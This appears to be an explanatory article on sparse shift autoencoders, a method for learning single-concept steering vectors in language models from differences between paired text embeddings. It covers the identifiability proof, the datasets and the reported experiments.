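# Sparse Shift Autoencoders: Learning Single-Concept Steering Vectors from Embedding Differences

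## The problem of mixed steering vectors and how the method addresses it

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) is a small neural network that finds directions inside a large language model, each meant to change one property of the text the model generates. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced it in February 2025, in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, and rewrote much of the paper a year later. The method is part of interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Its mathematics comes from causal representation learning, which studies when data are enough to recover the hidden factors that produced them. The method is distinctive in training on the differences between paired texts instead of on the texts themselves.

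### Steering and its standard methods

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it recomputes at each layer. Here, a text's embedding is the list for its last token, taken from the final layer unless stated otherwise. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the embedding while the model runs, to change what it writes next in a chosen way.

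Let z be the embedding of an English sentence and z̃ the embedding of its French translation. If z̃ − z is roughly the same for every sentence, then adding a single steering vector to any English embedding gives roughly the embedding of its French translation, and the model continues in French. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes less compute than further training, which makes it an attractive alternative for changing properties such as truthfulness.

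The simplest way to get such a vector is to collect pairs of texts that differ only in language, subtract the embeddings within each pair, and average the differences. The result is called the mean-difference vector. If the French texts also happen to be more formal, the average includes formality as well, and the steered model's output becomes both French and formal. Someone therefore has to choose the concept in advance and write pairs that keep everything else the same.

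A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labels instead of pairs. It predicts a property of the text from its embedding, such as whether the text is French, and its weight vector can also serve as a steering vector. Both methods are still used, but neither gives clean vectors, even with supervision. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed noise from vectors of both kinds in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, which raised steering success by 4–16% across six concepts.

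Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need neither pairs nor labels. An SAE rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In the basic design, the encoder computes a list of activations, ReLU(W_e(z − b_d) + b_e), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder adds up the columns of a matrix W_d, each weighted by its activation, and training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation. Every column of W_d is a candidate steering vector. People use the columns this way, and *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes their assumption that features which are easy to interpret will also steer well.

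That assumption is doubtful. Aaron Mueller, Andrew Lee, Shruti Joshi and colleagues studied sentiment, domain, voice and tense together in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, whose abstract appears on the *Shruti Joshi* page of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. A feature typically responded to only one concept, but steering with it often changed several, even in idealised settings. So a column can look like "the French feature" judging by what activates it, yet adding it can also change other concepts.

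### What reconstruction leaves open

The SSAE paper attributes mixed directions to a lack of identifiability. A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it must recover the true factors up to stated harmless ambiguities. For steering, these ambiguities are the order of the directions and the size and sign of each. For example, it doesn't matter whether language is the first direction or the seventh, and the user can flip a direction that points from French to English. This is called recovery up to permutation and scaling, and it doesn't allow a direction that mixes language with gender.

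Good reconstruction alone does not make an autoencoder identifiable. If we ignore the constants and the ReLU, an encoder W_e and decoder W_d that reconstruct perfectly satisfy W_d W_e z = z for every embedding z. For any invertible matrix M, replacing the decoder with W_d M and the encoder with M⁻¹W_e leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because M and M⁻¹ cancel, but each column of the new decoder is a mixture of the old columns.

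Let a be the direction from masculine to feminine and b the direction from English to French. One autoencoder might learn a and b, while another learns a + b and a − b. Both reconstruct the data with zero error, because a and b can be recovered from their sum and difference. But a user who adds a + b to make a text feminine also turns it into French. More data of the same kind would not help, because both autoencoders would have zero error on that too.

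Sparsity can help distinguish the true directions from mixtures of them. Describing a change of language alone takes one number when b is among the directions, but two when only the mixtures are. Ordinary SAEs already use sparsity, but they look for sparse descriptions of whole embeddings, and the sparsest description they find is not guaranteed to be the true one. Classical results on sparse coding do give guarantees, but only if the true directions are nearly uncorrelated. The revised version of the SSAE paper argues that concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness do not meet this condition. Its method instead requires sparse descriptions of the changes between texts.

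### From differences to single directions

The paper's example is the pair "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change between them (attractiveness, colour and finish), while the shape and type of object stay the same. The SSAE receives no information about which concepts changed or how many.

To see what subtraction does here, write c for the list of concept values in a text, one number per concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that the embedding is a linear function of that list:

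z = Ac

Each column of the matrix A is the direction that belongs to one concept. The second text has the embedding z̃ = Ac̃, with the same A, so the difference vector is

δᶻ = z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c) = Aδᶜ

The list δᶜ is the concept shift. For the two frames it has five entries, two of which are zero, and a zero entry removes its column from the difference between the embeddings. The zeros are for "round" and "frame", which contribute to both embeddings and so cancel. Any constant that the model adds to all embeddings cancels too. In ordinary prose, the proportion of zeros should be higher than two in five, because two related texts share topic, grammar, register and many less obvious features.

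Across a whole dataset, some concepts change in at least some pairs and others never do. Write V for the varying ones and A_V for the matterial columns of A, those belonging to V. Then

δᶻ = A_V δᶜ

where δᶜ now lists only the concepts in V. If every text in the dataset describes a frame, the kind of object is not in V, and no method that sees only differences can find a direction for it. The choice of pairs therefore fixes which concepts are there to be found, even though nobody has to name them.

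Write e_k for the list with a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere. Under the same hypothesis, raising concept k by an amount λ gives the embedding A(c + λe_k) = z + λAe_k, where Ae_k is column k of A. So the columns of A are the steering vectors, and each column works for every text because it does not depend on z. This result depends on the hypothesis, which has a long line of empirical support, from word analogies to probes, but remains an assumption. Its theoretical backing is best for the final layer, which is why the paper's main experiments use that layer.

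What remains is to recover the columns of A_V from difference vectors alone. The SSAE has an encoder r and a decoder q, both affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

r(δᶻ) = W_e(δᶻ − b_d) + b_e

q(s) = W_d s + b_d, where s = r(δᶻ)

The list s is the network's estimate of the concept shift. Its entries can be negative because the network applies no ReLU to them, so one column can represent both the shift from English to French and the reverse. In the theory, s has exactly one entry per varying concept. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, and in the language model experiments s has as many entries as the embedding.

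Training minimises the reconstruction error, ‖δᶻ − q(r(δᶻ))‖², averaged over the pairs. In practice each pair's error is divided by ‖δᶻ‖², so pairs with large differences do not dominate. On its own this would leave the mixtures of the previous section in place. The second ingredient is a limit on how many entries of s may be non-zero on average:

average of ‖r(δᶻ)‖₀ ≤ β

The ℓ0 "norm" ‖·‖₀ counts non-zero entries. Suppose a third of the pairs in a dataset change only gender, a third change only language, and a third change both. With the true directions a and b, the counts are 1, 1 and 2, which average 4/3. With the mixtures a + b and a − b, they are 2, 2 and 1 (if the two changes are of equal size), which average 5/3. Limiting the average count to β = 4/3 therefore allows the true directions and excludes the mixtures. If every pair changed both concepts equally, the mixtures would give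 the sparser description. This is why the guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the combination of concepts that change varies across pairs.

Gradient descent cannot work with a count, which stays flat under small changes of the weights and then jumps. The training therefore replaces it with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, averaged over the N pairs and the entries of s:

(1 / (|V|N)) · Σ ‖r(δᶻ)‖₁ ≤ β

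When the sum of absolute values replaces the count, β no longer stands for a number of concepts. The sum also separates the true directions from the mixtures less clearly. In the example, if a and b are perpendicular and all directions have length one, the average sum is 4/3 for the true directions and about 1.41 for the mixtures, a gap of 6%, compared with 25% for the count. The proof concerns the count, so the trained network approximates the one in the theorem.

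After training, each column of the decoder matrix W_d is a steering vector. On their workshop poster, Joshi and colleagues write the steered embedding as z + q̂(e_k), the original embedding plus the decoded version of "concept k and nothing else". The columns are unlabelled, so to find out what column k does, the user adds it to an embedding, lets the model generate text, and looks at what has changed. A person therefore still has to interpret the vectors, but does so after they have been learned.

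The amount of supervision the pairs provide depends on where they come from. According to the revised version, any two prompts drawn at random from a dataset can form a pair. However, its evaluation uses benchmarks with explicit contrastive pairs, which someone has already designed to differ in a meaningful way.

### Training

Most SAEs encourage sparsity by adding a penalty to the loss, the ℓ1 norm times a weight that the researcher adjusts until the result looks sparse enough. The SSAE instead sets a hard limit, β, on the norm. Its training uses the Lagrangian, which adds to the loss a multiplier times the amount by which the norm exceeds β. The optimiser changes the network's weights to lower this sum and the multiplier to raise it, so the pressure towards sparsity grows while the norm is over the limit and eases once it is under. The implementation uses cooper, a library for constrained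 optimisation. Both sets of updates use ExtraAdam, a variant of the Adam optimiser that extrapolates from past gradients to keep these opposing updates stable.

The authors give two reasons for limiting the ℓ1 norm instead of penalizing it. A limit is easier to set than a penalty weight, whose effect on sparsity is indirect and sometimes abrupt, and ℓ1 penalties tend to shrink activations that should be large. The second reason is less convincing because the limit is still on the ℓ1 norm, and wherever it binds, its Lagrange multiplier acts on the weights just as a penalty weight would.

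An ℓ1 limit can be met without making s sparse, by shrinking all the entries of s and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. To prevent this, the training rescales every column of W_d to length one after each step and removes the part of the gradient that would only change a column's length. It also applies layer normalisation, which gives a list of numbers a standard mean and spread, to the input data and again after the encoder. This second normalisation is another small departure from the theory, since dividing each list by its own spread is not an affine operation. A training run takes between 5 and 45 minutes on average on A100 graphics processors, depending on the dataset.

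The authors choose the learning rate and β by measuring agreement between random seeds. The usual criterion, low error on held-out data, doesn't help here because mixed directions can also reconstruct the data perfectly. For each setting, they train several networks from different starting weights and compare each pair by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between two sets of factors after the best one-to-one matching. The setting's score is the median MCC over all pairs. Using five seeds, and so ten pairs, they chose a learning rate of 0.005 for two of the small word datasets, with β at 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other.

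The idea fits the theory well, because networks that have all learned the true directions must agree up to permutation and scaling. It also needs no labels. However, agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because five networks could all learn the same mixture. The paper reports that, on data with known concepts, settings with high agreement typically also score well against those concepts, which is somewhat reassuring.

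### Versions of the paper

The first version of the paper dates from 14 February 2025. Joshi and colleagues presented the work as a poster on 19 July 2025 at the Actionable Interpretability workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The poster's experiments used embeddings from Meta's Llama 3.1. The revised version, of 27 February 2026, has a new title and largely new experiments, most of them on Google's Gemma 2 and the small research model Pythia.

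The revised PDF also has a line placing it in the proceedings of ICML 2026, but this does not show that the conference accepted it. The revised version went online after the 28 January deadline for full papers and two months before the decisions, which AIScholar's *ICML 2026* page dates to 30 April. The publication list on Mila's *Shruti Joshi* page includes an ICML acceptance for a different paper but omits this one, so the workshop is its only confirmed venue.

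## The proof that sparse differences reveal single concepts

Joshi and colleagues prove the SSAE's guarantee in two steps. Zero reconstruction error narrows the learned directions to mixtures of the true ones, and the limit on non-zero entries then excludes the mixtures. Both steps concern an ideal case, with unlimited data and a network that reaches the exact optimum, and the proof requires four assumptions.

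### The four assumptions

The proof starts from the linear representation hypothesis, z = Ac, where z is the embedding and c is the vector of concepts. People use "linear" to describe two findings, that a linear probe can read a concept from an embedding and that adding a fixed vector changes the concept. Joshi and colleagues argue that these are equivalent. If a given concept shift adds the same vector regardless of the original text, the map from concepts to embeddings has the same slope everywhere, so it is linear apart from a constant.

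Next, A_V must be injective, meaning that two different concept shifts never produce the same difference vector. Its columns must therefore be linearly independent, so the number of varying concepts cannot exceed the embedding dimension, which is typically a few thousand in a language model. The model probably represents far more concepts than that, so no method could invert the full matrix A, but the proof needs only the columns for the concepts that vary.

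The shifts δᶜ must also span the concept space ℝ^|V|. If length always changed in proportion to formality across the text pairs, the two would act as a single concept in the data.

The last assumption is about diversity, and it has two conditions. Write S for the set of concepts that change in a given pair. For every varying concept k, the sets that leave k out must together cover all the other concepts:

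⋃ {S : k ∉ S} = V \ {k}

In other words, for any two concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others do the reverse. Each pair can still change many concepts. With ten varying concepts, every pair may change nine, as long as each concept stays fixed in some pairs. Concepts may also be correlated, so language and formality could change together in 90% of the pairs.

The other condition is that, for each set S, the sizes of the shifts have a joint probability density. An exact relation between them, such as two shifts of equal size, then has probability zero. (This condition already implies that the shifts span the space, so spanning is a separate requirement only for the first step of the proof.)

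### Recovery up to a mixture

Without the sparsity limit, one solution is easy to write down. Let the decoder be A_V and the encoder its pseudo-inverse A_V⁺, which satisfies A_V⁺A_V = I because A_V is injective. For every pair,

A_V A_V⁺ δᶻ = A_V A_V⁺ A_V δᶜ = A_V δᶜ = δᶻ

The error is zero, so every optimal network must also have zero error. Take any such network and write R for its encoder matrix and Q for its decoder matrix (the proof leaves out the constants). Then

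A_V δᶜ = Q R A_V δᶜ

for every shift that can occur. Because the shifts span the space, we can pick |V| linearly independent ones and make them the columns of an invertible matrix C. This gives A_V C = Q R A_V C, and cancelling C leaves A_V = Q R A_V. The matrix R A_V is square, and it must be injective because A_V is, so it is invertible. Call its inverse L. It follows that

Q = A_V L and s = R δᶻ = L⁻¹ δᶜ

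The network has therefore found the right subspace and lost no information about the shifts, but this is not enough for steering. If a_j is the column of A_V for concept j, then column k of the decoder is Σ_j L_jk a_j, and adding it to an embedding changes each concept j by L_jk. Since L can be any invertible matrix, each learned vector may change every varying concept. One could work out L⁻¹ afterwards from pairs that differ in a single concept, but would need such pairs for every concept.

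### Counting the non-zero entries

Now add the limit and set β to E‖δᶜ‖₀, the average number of concepts that change in a pair. The encoder A_V⁺ returns δᶜ itself, so the true solution meets the limit exactly and still has zero error. Every optimum of the constrained problem must therefore have zero error as well, which means that s = L⁻¹δᶜ as before. The limit becomes

E‖L⁻¹δᶜ‖₀ ≤ E‖δᶜ‖₀

Joshi and colleagues use a counting argument from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) to find which matrices L satisfy this.

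Let M = L⁻¹, and let N_j be the set of positions where row j of M is non-zero. Entry j of s is a weighted sum of the shifts of the concepts in N_j. In a pair where the concepts in S change, this entry is zero if S and N_j share no concept. If they overlap, the entry is a weighted sum of shift sizes that have a density, so it is non-zero with probability one. So s has, on average, as many non-zero entries as there are rows j for which N_j overlaps S. The true code has one non-zero entry for each concept in S.

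Because M is invertible, we can reorder its rows so that no diagonal entry is zero (otherwise every term of its determinant would be zero). N_j then contains j, so entry j of s is non-zero whenever concept j changes. The learned code therefore has at least as many non-zero entries as the true code in every pair. The limit allows no more than that, so entry j can be non-zero only when concept j changes.

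N_j therefore cannot contain any concept from a set S that leaves out j. By the diversity assumption, those sets together cover every concept except j. This leaves N_j = {j}, so each row of M has a single non-zero entry. M, and therefore L, can only reorder and rescale, so each decoder column is a multiple of one true direction.

The result depends on choosing the right β. A larger value may allow mixtures of concepts again, and a smaller one excludes the true solution. In practice, the choice of β is based on agreement between training runs, not on this average.

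Most of this argument comes from earlier work by Lachapelle and colleagues on multi-task learning, where many prediction tasks share one representation and each task uses only some of its factors. Each task's weights correspond to a concept shift in the SSAE's proof. Lachapelle and colleagues also proved a version that limits the average number of factors per task, which is the form the SSAE uses.

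*A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used the same argument for unpaired observations that each reveal only some of the hidden variables. One of its two results covers linear mixing and makes no parametric assumptions about the causal model, according to Xu's summary. Sébastien Lachapelle is an author of all three papers, and the SSAE paper credits earlier work for the counting argument. Its contribution is to apply the argument to differences between language model embeddings, which avoids inverting A, and to show that the resulting decoder columns are steering vectors.

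### An example with two concepts

Take again the dataset in which equal thirds of the pairs change only gender, only language, or both. Let x₁ be the shift in gender and x₂ the shift in language, with directions a₁ and a₂. This time the mixture keeps a₁ and replaces only a₂, with a₁ + a₂. It reconstructs the data perfectly, since

x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ = (x₁ − x₂)a₁ + x₂(a₁ + a₂)

and its code is (x₁ − x₂, x₂). The table gives the number of non-zero entries. (The calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper.)

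| Concepts that change | True code | Mixed code, sizes vary continuously | Mixed code, every shift +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |

When the shift sizes vary continuously, a limit of 4/3 excludes the mixture. But when every shift is exactly +1, x₁ − x₂ is zero in every pair that changes both concepts, so the mixture also averages 4/3 and the guarantee fails.

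This matters in practice because gender and language in the paper's word pairs are essentially on/off concepts, with few possible shift sizes. One of the word datasets has this mix of equal thirds. The original condition of Lachapelle and colleagues is somewhat weaker than requiring a density. It requires only that weighted sums cancel with probability zero, but it also fails when two or more concepts change together and their shifts take finitely many values. Only the paper's purely synthetic data, with shift sizes drawn from a uniform distribution, satisfy the condition by construction.

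The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the shifts are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the mixed code averages 3/2 and the true code is again sparser. Data with pairs in both directions, such as English to French and French to English, is therefore safer than data with pairs in only one direction.

The varied sets are just as important. If we remove the pairs that change only language, both codes have one non-zero entry when gender changes alone and two when both change, even if the sizes vary continuously. The limit then cannot exclude the mixture, because language never changes without gender. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without varied sets, some groups of factors would stay mixed while others separate. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) proved a result of this kind for a related setting, in which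 the hidden factors influence each other sparsely over time or respond sparsely to actions.

### From a count to a sum

Training replaces the theorem's count of nonzero entries (ℓ0) with the sum of their absolute values (ℓ1). Unlike the count, this sum depends on the angles between the concept directions, because every decoder column has length one.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ have length one and an inner product of −0.8, and all shifts are +1. The true code's sums are 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33. In the mixture, a₁ + a₂ has length √(1 + 1 − 1.6) ≈ 0.63. Scaling it to length one reduces its entry in the code to 0.63, so the sums are 1, 1.63 and 0.63, an average of about 1.09. A limit of 1.33 allows both codes, but a limit of 1.2 allows the mixture and excludes the true code.

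Like the table, this example is an illustration, not a result from the paper, but it doesn't depend on the shifts being equal. If their sizes are independent and uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, all four assumptions hold, and the mixture's sum still averages only about 1.20. The outcome depends on the angle between the directions. With shifts of +1, the mixture has the smaller sum whenever the inner product is below −0.5, while for perpendicular directions its sum averages 1.61, and the true code's is much smaller.

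So the proof covers strongly correlated directions, but the trained network may not recover them. There is some evidence that replacing the count with a convex penalty can work. Lachapelle and colleagues did this too, and on images of 3D shapes they recovered the true factors well for some penalty strengths, even when the factors were highly correlated. However, those were correlations between the factors' values, which are different from the angles between concept directions in a language model.

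### Randomly paired texts

The first version of the SSAE paper suggested easily collected pairs, such as social media posts and their replies, which at least share a topic. The revised version allows pairs of randomly drawn prompts, which may differ in almost everything, and this makes the assumptions harder to satisfy in two ways.

In a broad dataset, nearly every concept differs in at least some random pairs, so V, the set of varying concepts, approaches the full set of concepts. Joshi and colleagues expect the full set to be much larger than the number of embedding dimensions. If they are right, A_V cannot be injective for such a dataset. A narrow dataset avoids this problem.

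The theorem also needs shifts that are sometimes exactly zero and otherwise vary continuously. Random pairs supply the zeros for an on/off concept, since two texts often agree on it, and they produce many different sets S. Lachapelle and colleagues show that when there are very many sets, they usually meet the condition on varied sets. But an on/off concept's nonzero shifts don't vary continuously. A graded concept such as formality can shift by any amount, but two random texts almost never have exactly the same formality, so it changes in every pair. If every concept changed in every pair, E‖δᶜ‖₀ would equal |V|, and the limit would exclude nothing.

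Concepts that are absent from most texts and present to varying degrees in the rest satisfy both requirements, but subtraction makes their description less sparse. A concept present in 5% of texts has a non-zero shift in almost 10% of random pairs, so an ordinary SAE would have the sparser problem. Training on differences makes most sense for pairs that have a lot in common, but these have to be selected. Random pairing avoids that work, but it removes much of the reason to expect the guarantee to hold.

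### Concepts that are not single directions

The theory gives each concept one number and one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that some concepts have richer shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B. They filled text templates with different values of a concept and projected the activations onto their main axes of variation. The days of the week formed a cycle, and colours lay on a curved surface with a circular dimension for hue and a second dimension for lightness. The shapes also affected the output. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples smoothly changed the probabilities of the related words.

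No single vector can move every point of a circle one step along it. The vector from Monday to Tuesday points in the wrong direction if we start from Friday. We could describe the circle with two linear concepts, one for each axis of its plane, but these would usually change together, and the choice of axes would be arbitrary. At most, we could expect an SSAE to recover the plane. This also limits what we can conclude from agreement between training runs. Bhalla and colleagues point out that different runs of an SAE may divide the same curved shape in different but equally valid ways.

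Still, this evidence is weaker against some uses of the method than others. Two points always lie on a line, so a contrast between two languages, such as English and French, can have a single direction even if all the languages together form a complicated shape. The activations also came from an intermediate layer, while the theoretical argument for linearity is strongest at the last layer.

The first version of the SSAE paper treated a variable with ten values, such as colour, as 45 binary concepts, one for each pair of values. The theorem does not apply to these concepts because it requires their directions to be linearly independent. The step from red to green, for example, is the step from red to blue plus the step from blue to green. The differences between ten points span at most nine dimensions, so the 45 directions cannot all be independent.

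### Other guarantees

Unlike the SSAE's theorem, the classical guarantees for sparse coding can cover more directions than dimensions, but only if the directions are nearly uncorrelated. A theorem in Bhalla and colleagues' paper uses a condition of this type. If a concept's shape occupies k dimensions, the inner product between any two unit directions must stay below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. This bound is 1/3 for k = 2 and 1/9 for k = 5. The SSAE's theorem allows an inner product of 0.99, since it requires only linear independence. This is an advantage for concepts that lie close together, although the ℓ1 limit may reduce it.

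The closest earlier work on language models is by Rajendran and colleagues (2024), who treat concepts as linear subspaces of the representation. According to Joshi and colleagues, this method uses a separate dataset for each condition on the concepts and recovers a chosen set of concepts up to a linear transformation, without a sparsity constraint. That result corresponds to the first step of the SSAE proof. Someone has to choose the concepts for the method's datasets, whereas the SSAE proof relies on varied changes and sparsity to separate concepts that nobody has named.

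In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues also prove recovery up to permutation and scaling, but they use the model's behaviour instead of paired texts. They sort prompts into classes by how the model responds, for example by how likely it is to say that the person in a short biography earns a six-figure salary. Their key assumption is that each concept alone separates at least one pair of classes, so changing only gender, for example, must move some biographies from one class to another. The SSAE doesn't need any pair of texts to differ in only one concept, but the set of concepts that change must vary across pairs, and the sizes of the shifts must be continuous.

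## Experiments on recovering concepts

Joshi and colleagues tested the guarantee on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts, and on embeddings from three language models, where the true concepts are unknown. They scored every test with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), but a high score is much stronger evidence in some tests than in others.

### The mean correlation coefficient

The MCC compares two lists of factors that may be in different orders. Suppose one list is (x₁, x₂) and the other is (y₁, y₂). We start with the absolute correlation between every x and every y:

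| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

We then choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total absolute correlation. Matching x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂ gives 0.5, while matching x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁ gives 1.7. The MCC is the mean absolute correlation in the better matching, here 1.7/2 = 0.85. Matching makes the order of the factors irrelevant, and absolute correlations don't depend on their scale or sign, so factors that agree up to permutation and scaling have an MCC of 1.

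Middling scores are harder to interpret. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with equal variance, and a network learns x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, all four correlations are 1/√2 in absolute value. The MCC is then 0.71, even though each learned factor mixes x₁ and x₂ equally.

If the true concepts or their labels are known, one of the two lists can come from them and the other from the trained network, which measures alignment. Otherwise, both lists can come from networks trained with different random seeds, which measures only agreement. The first version of the SSAE paper used agreement for its language model tests, comparing the decoder columns of five networks in ten pairs. The revised version states that it measures alignment with concept labels. Its appendix still describes agreement between runs as the fallback, but this can't be computed for one of the baselines, a single pretrained SAE with no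 second run to compare.

### The datasets

Joshi and colleagues built five small datasets of words and phrases. Each dataset's name includes the number of concepts that vary across the dataset and the maximum number that can change in one pair.

- LANG(1,1) pairs English words for household objects with their French translations.
- GENDER(1,1) pairs masculine words with feminine ones.
- BINARY(2,2) has equal numbers of pairs that change gender, language, or both. "Brother" and "sister" differ only in gender, while "Duc" and "Duchess" differ in both.
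- CORR(2,1) contains words for professions, translated between English and either French or German, such as "Teacher" and "Enseignant" or "Lehrer" and "teacher". Its two concepts are the English–French contrast and the English–German contrast.
- CAT(135,3) contains phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe". Colour, shape and object each have ten possible values, and every pair of values counts as a concept.

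These datasets have only about 100 to 200 pairs each, and they are not perfectly clean. The published samples for CORR include the pair "headmaster" and "headmistress", which differ in gender but not language.

The other four datasets come from existing benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly. Each pair consists of a question with a wrong answer that reflects a common falsehood, then the same question with the correct answer. The revised version of the paper adds contrastive data on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and gender and occupation. The gender and occupation data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies.

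### Recovery of known concepts

The synthetic tests check the theorem most directly. Joshi and colleagues made each difference vector by taking a list of zeros, changing some entries by amounts drawn from a uniform distribution, and multiplying the result by a dense matrix. They compared the network's code with the true shifts. Their baseline was an affine autoencoder, the same network without the sparsity limit.

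With three concepts, of which at most two change at once, the SSAE's MCC was 0.999 and the baseline's was 0.873. With ten concepts and at most seven changes, the scores were 0.993 and 0.769. So the ℓ1 limit can replace the count used in the proof, at least on data that fit the assumptions. Concept directions at unfavourable angles, for which a mixture has a lower ℓ1 norm, would need a separate test.

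### Agreement between runs on Llama

The first version used final-layer embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B. Joshi and colleagues repeated the test after multiplying every embedding by a dense invertible matrix, which mixes the coordinates further. The table gives the MCC between training runs.

| Dataset | SSAE | Affine autoencoder | SSAE, extra mixing | Affine autoencoder, extra mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
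| LANG(1,1) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| GENDER(1,1) | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| BINARY(2,2) | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.990 | 0.796 |
| CORR(2,1) | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.630 |
| CAT(135,3) | 0.906 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.546 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.952 | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.751 |

The SSAE is more consistent than the baseline on every dataset, although on CORR without extra mixing the gap of 0.06 is smaller than the baseline's spread of 0.08. Extra mixing makes the baseline much worse but hardly affects the SSAE. The theory predicts this result for the SSAE because the new matrix becomes part of A_V. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the language model's original embeddings may already keep some concepts partly separate, which would make them easier for the baseline.

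Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise call agreement a prerequisite for recovering true concepts. They also show that two SAEs can have the same decoder columns and still give different codes for the same input. The Llama scores compare only the decoders, so they are not enough to establish agreement.

Agreement between runs does not prove that a model has recovered the concepts. On BINARY, the affine autoencoder can use any invertible mixture of gender and language without increasing its reconstruction error, yet its runs agree at 0.936. Something other than identifiability must make their solutions similar, perhaps the optimiser or the weight initialisation. The SSAE has the same architecture and may share some of this bias.

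Agreement is better supported as a rough guide to recovery. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared agreement with true recovery for several kinds of SAE in 16 synthetic settings and found a correlation of 0.90 for the decoder columns and 0.99 for the codes. They recommend agreement as a complementary measure for real models but say explicitly that it does not establish recovery.

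### Datasets that cannot test the theorem

Three of the six Llama datasets have only one varying concept, so the SSAE's code had only one entry. The theorem doesn't need sparsity in this case, because the first step of its proof recovers the concept up to an invertible |V| × |V| matrix, which here is a single number that can only rescale the concept. The SSAE's lead on TruthfulQA therefore cannot come from the mechanism in the proof. It may come from differences in training or from other properties that change between the answers.

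Another complication is that every TruthfulQA pair goes from false to true. If the shift were exactly the same size each time, the decoder could reproduce it with its constant b_d alone, leaving the code at zero. The decoder's one column could then represent something else, such as answer length. The proof leaves out the constants, so it doesn't cover this case.

CAT has many concepts, but they violate the assumption that A_V is injective. The contrasts between ten values span at most nine dimensions, so the colour, shape and object contrasts together span at most 3 × 9 = 27. A_V has 135 columns, so it cannot be injective, however large the embedding is.

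The SSAE's encoder also cannot produce the intended code. A linear encoder must give a red–green pair the sum of the codes for red–blue and blue–green, which has two non-zero entries, while the intended code has one. Adding a constant does not help, since each group of three colours would need a different constant. The decoder columns could still resemble the contrasts, but with at most 200 pairs and three changes per pair, each contrast appears only about four times on average. An agreement of 0.906 under these conditions is interesting but does not confirm the theorem.

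### Alignment with labels on Gemma and Pythia

The revised version compares the SSAE with a supervised linear probe and four ordinary SAEs, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. One of the four is a public, pretrained SAE, taken from the GemmaScope collection for Gemma and called PythiaSAE for Pythia. Joshi and colleagues trained the other three from scratch, each with a different rule for making the code sparse: ReLU, TopK (which keeps the 32 largest activations) and JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature).

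On Gemma, the large gap is on CORR, where the SSAE scores 0.90 and GemmaScope 0.58. On refusal, the unsupervised methods' scores are within each other's spread. The table shows the MCC on Pythia and includes only the best of the three SAEs trained from scratch.

| Dataset | SSAE | PythiaSAE | Best SAE trained from scratch | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANG(1,1) | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
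| GENDER(1,1) | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| BINARY(2,2) | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| CORR(2,1) | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Sycophancy | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.79 ± 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

CORR should suit the SSAE because each pair is meant to change exactly one of its two concepts, so two shifts can never cancel, even if every shift has the same size. Unlike BINARY, CORR therefore satisfies the weaker condition of Lachapelle and colleagues. But the SSAE's advantage over a pretrained SAE almost disappears on Pythia, where the scores are 0.71 and 0.70. Only the SAEs trained from scratch remain far behind.

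The SSAE beats PythiaSAE by more than its own spread on only two datasets, TruthfulQA and refusal. It scores lowest of all six methods on sycophancy. The linear probe scores 0.98 on that dataset, so the embeddings contain a direction that tracks the label almost perfectly, but none of the unsupervised methods finds it. The probe also scores highest on the other three real datasets, though only narrowly on TruthfulQA. It has the advantage of using the labels, which the SSAE is supposed to work without.

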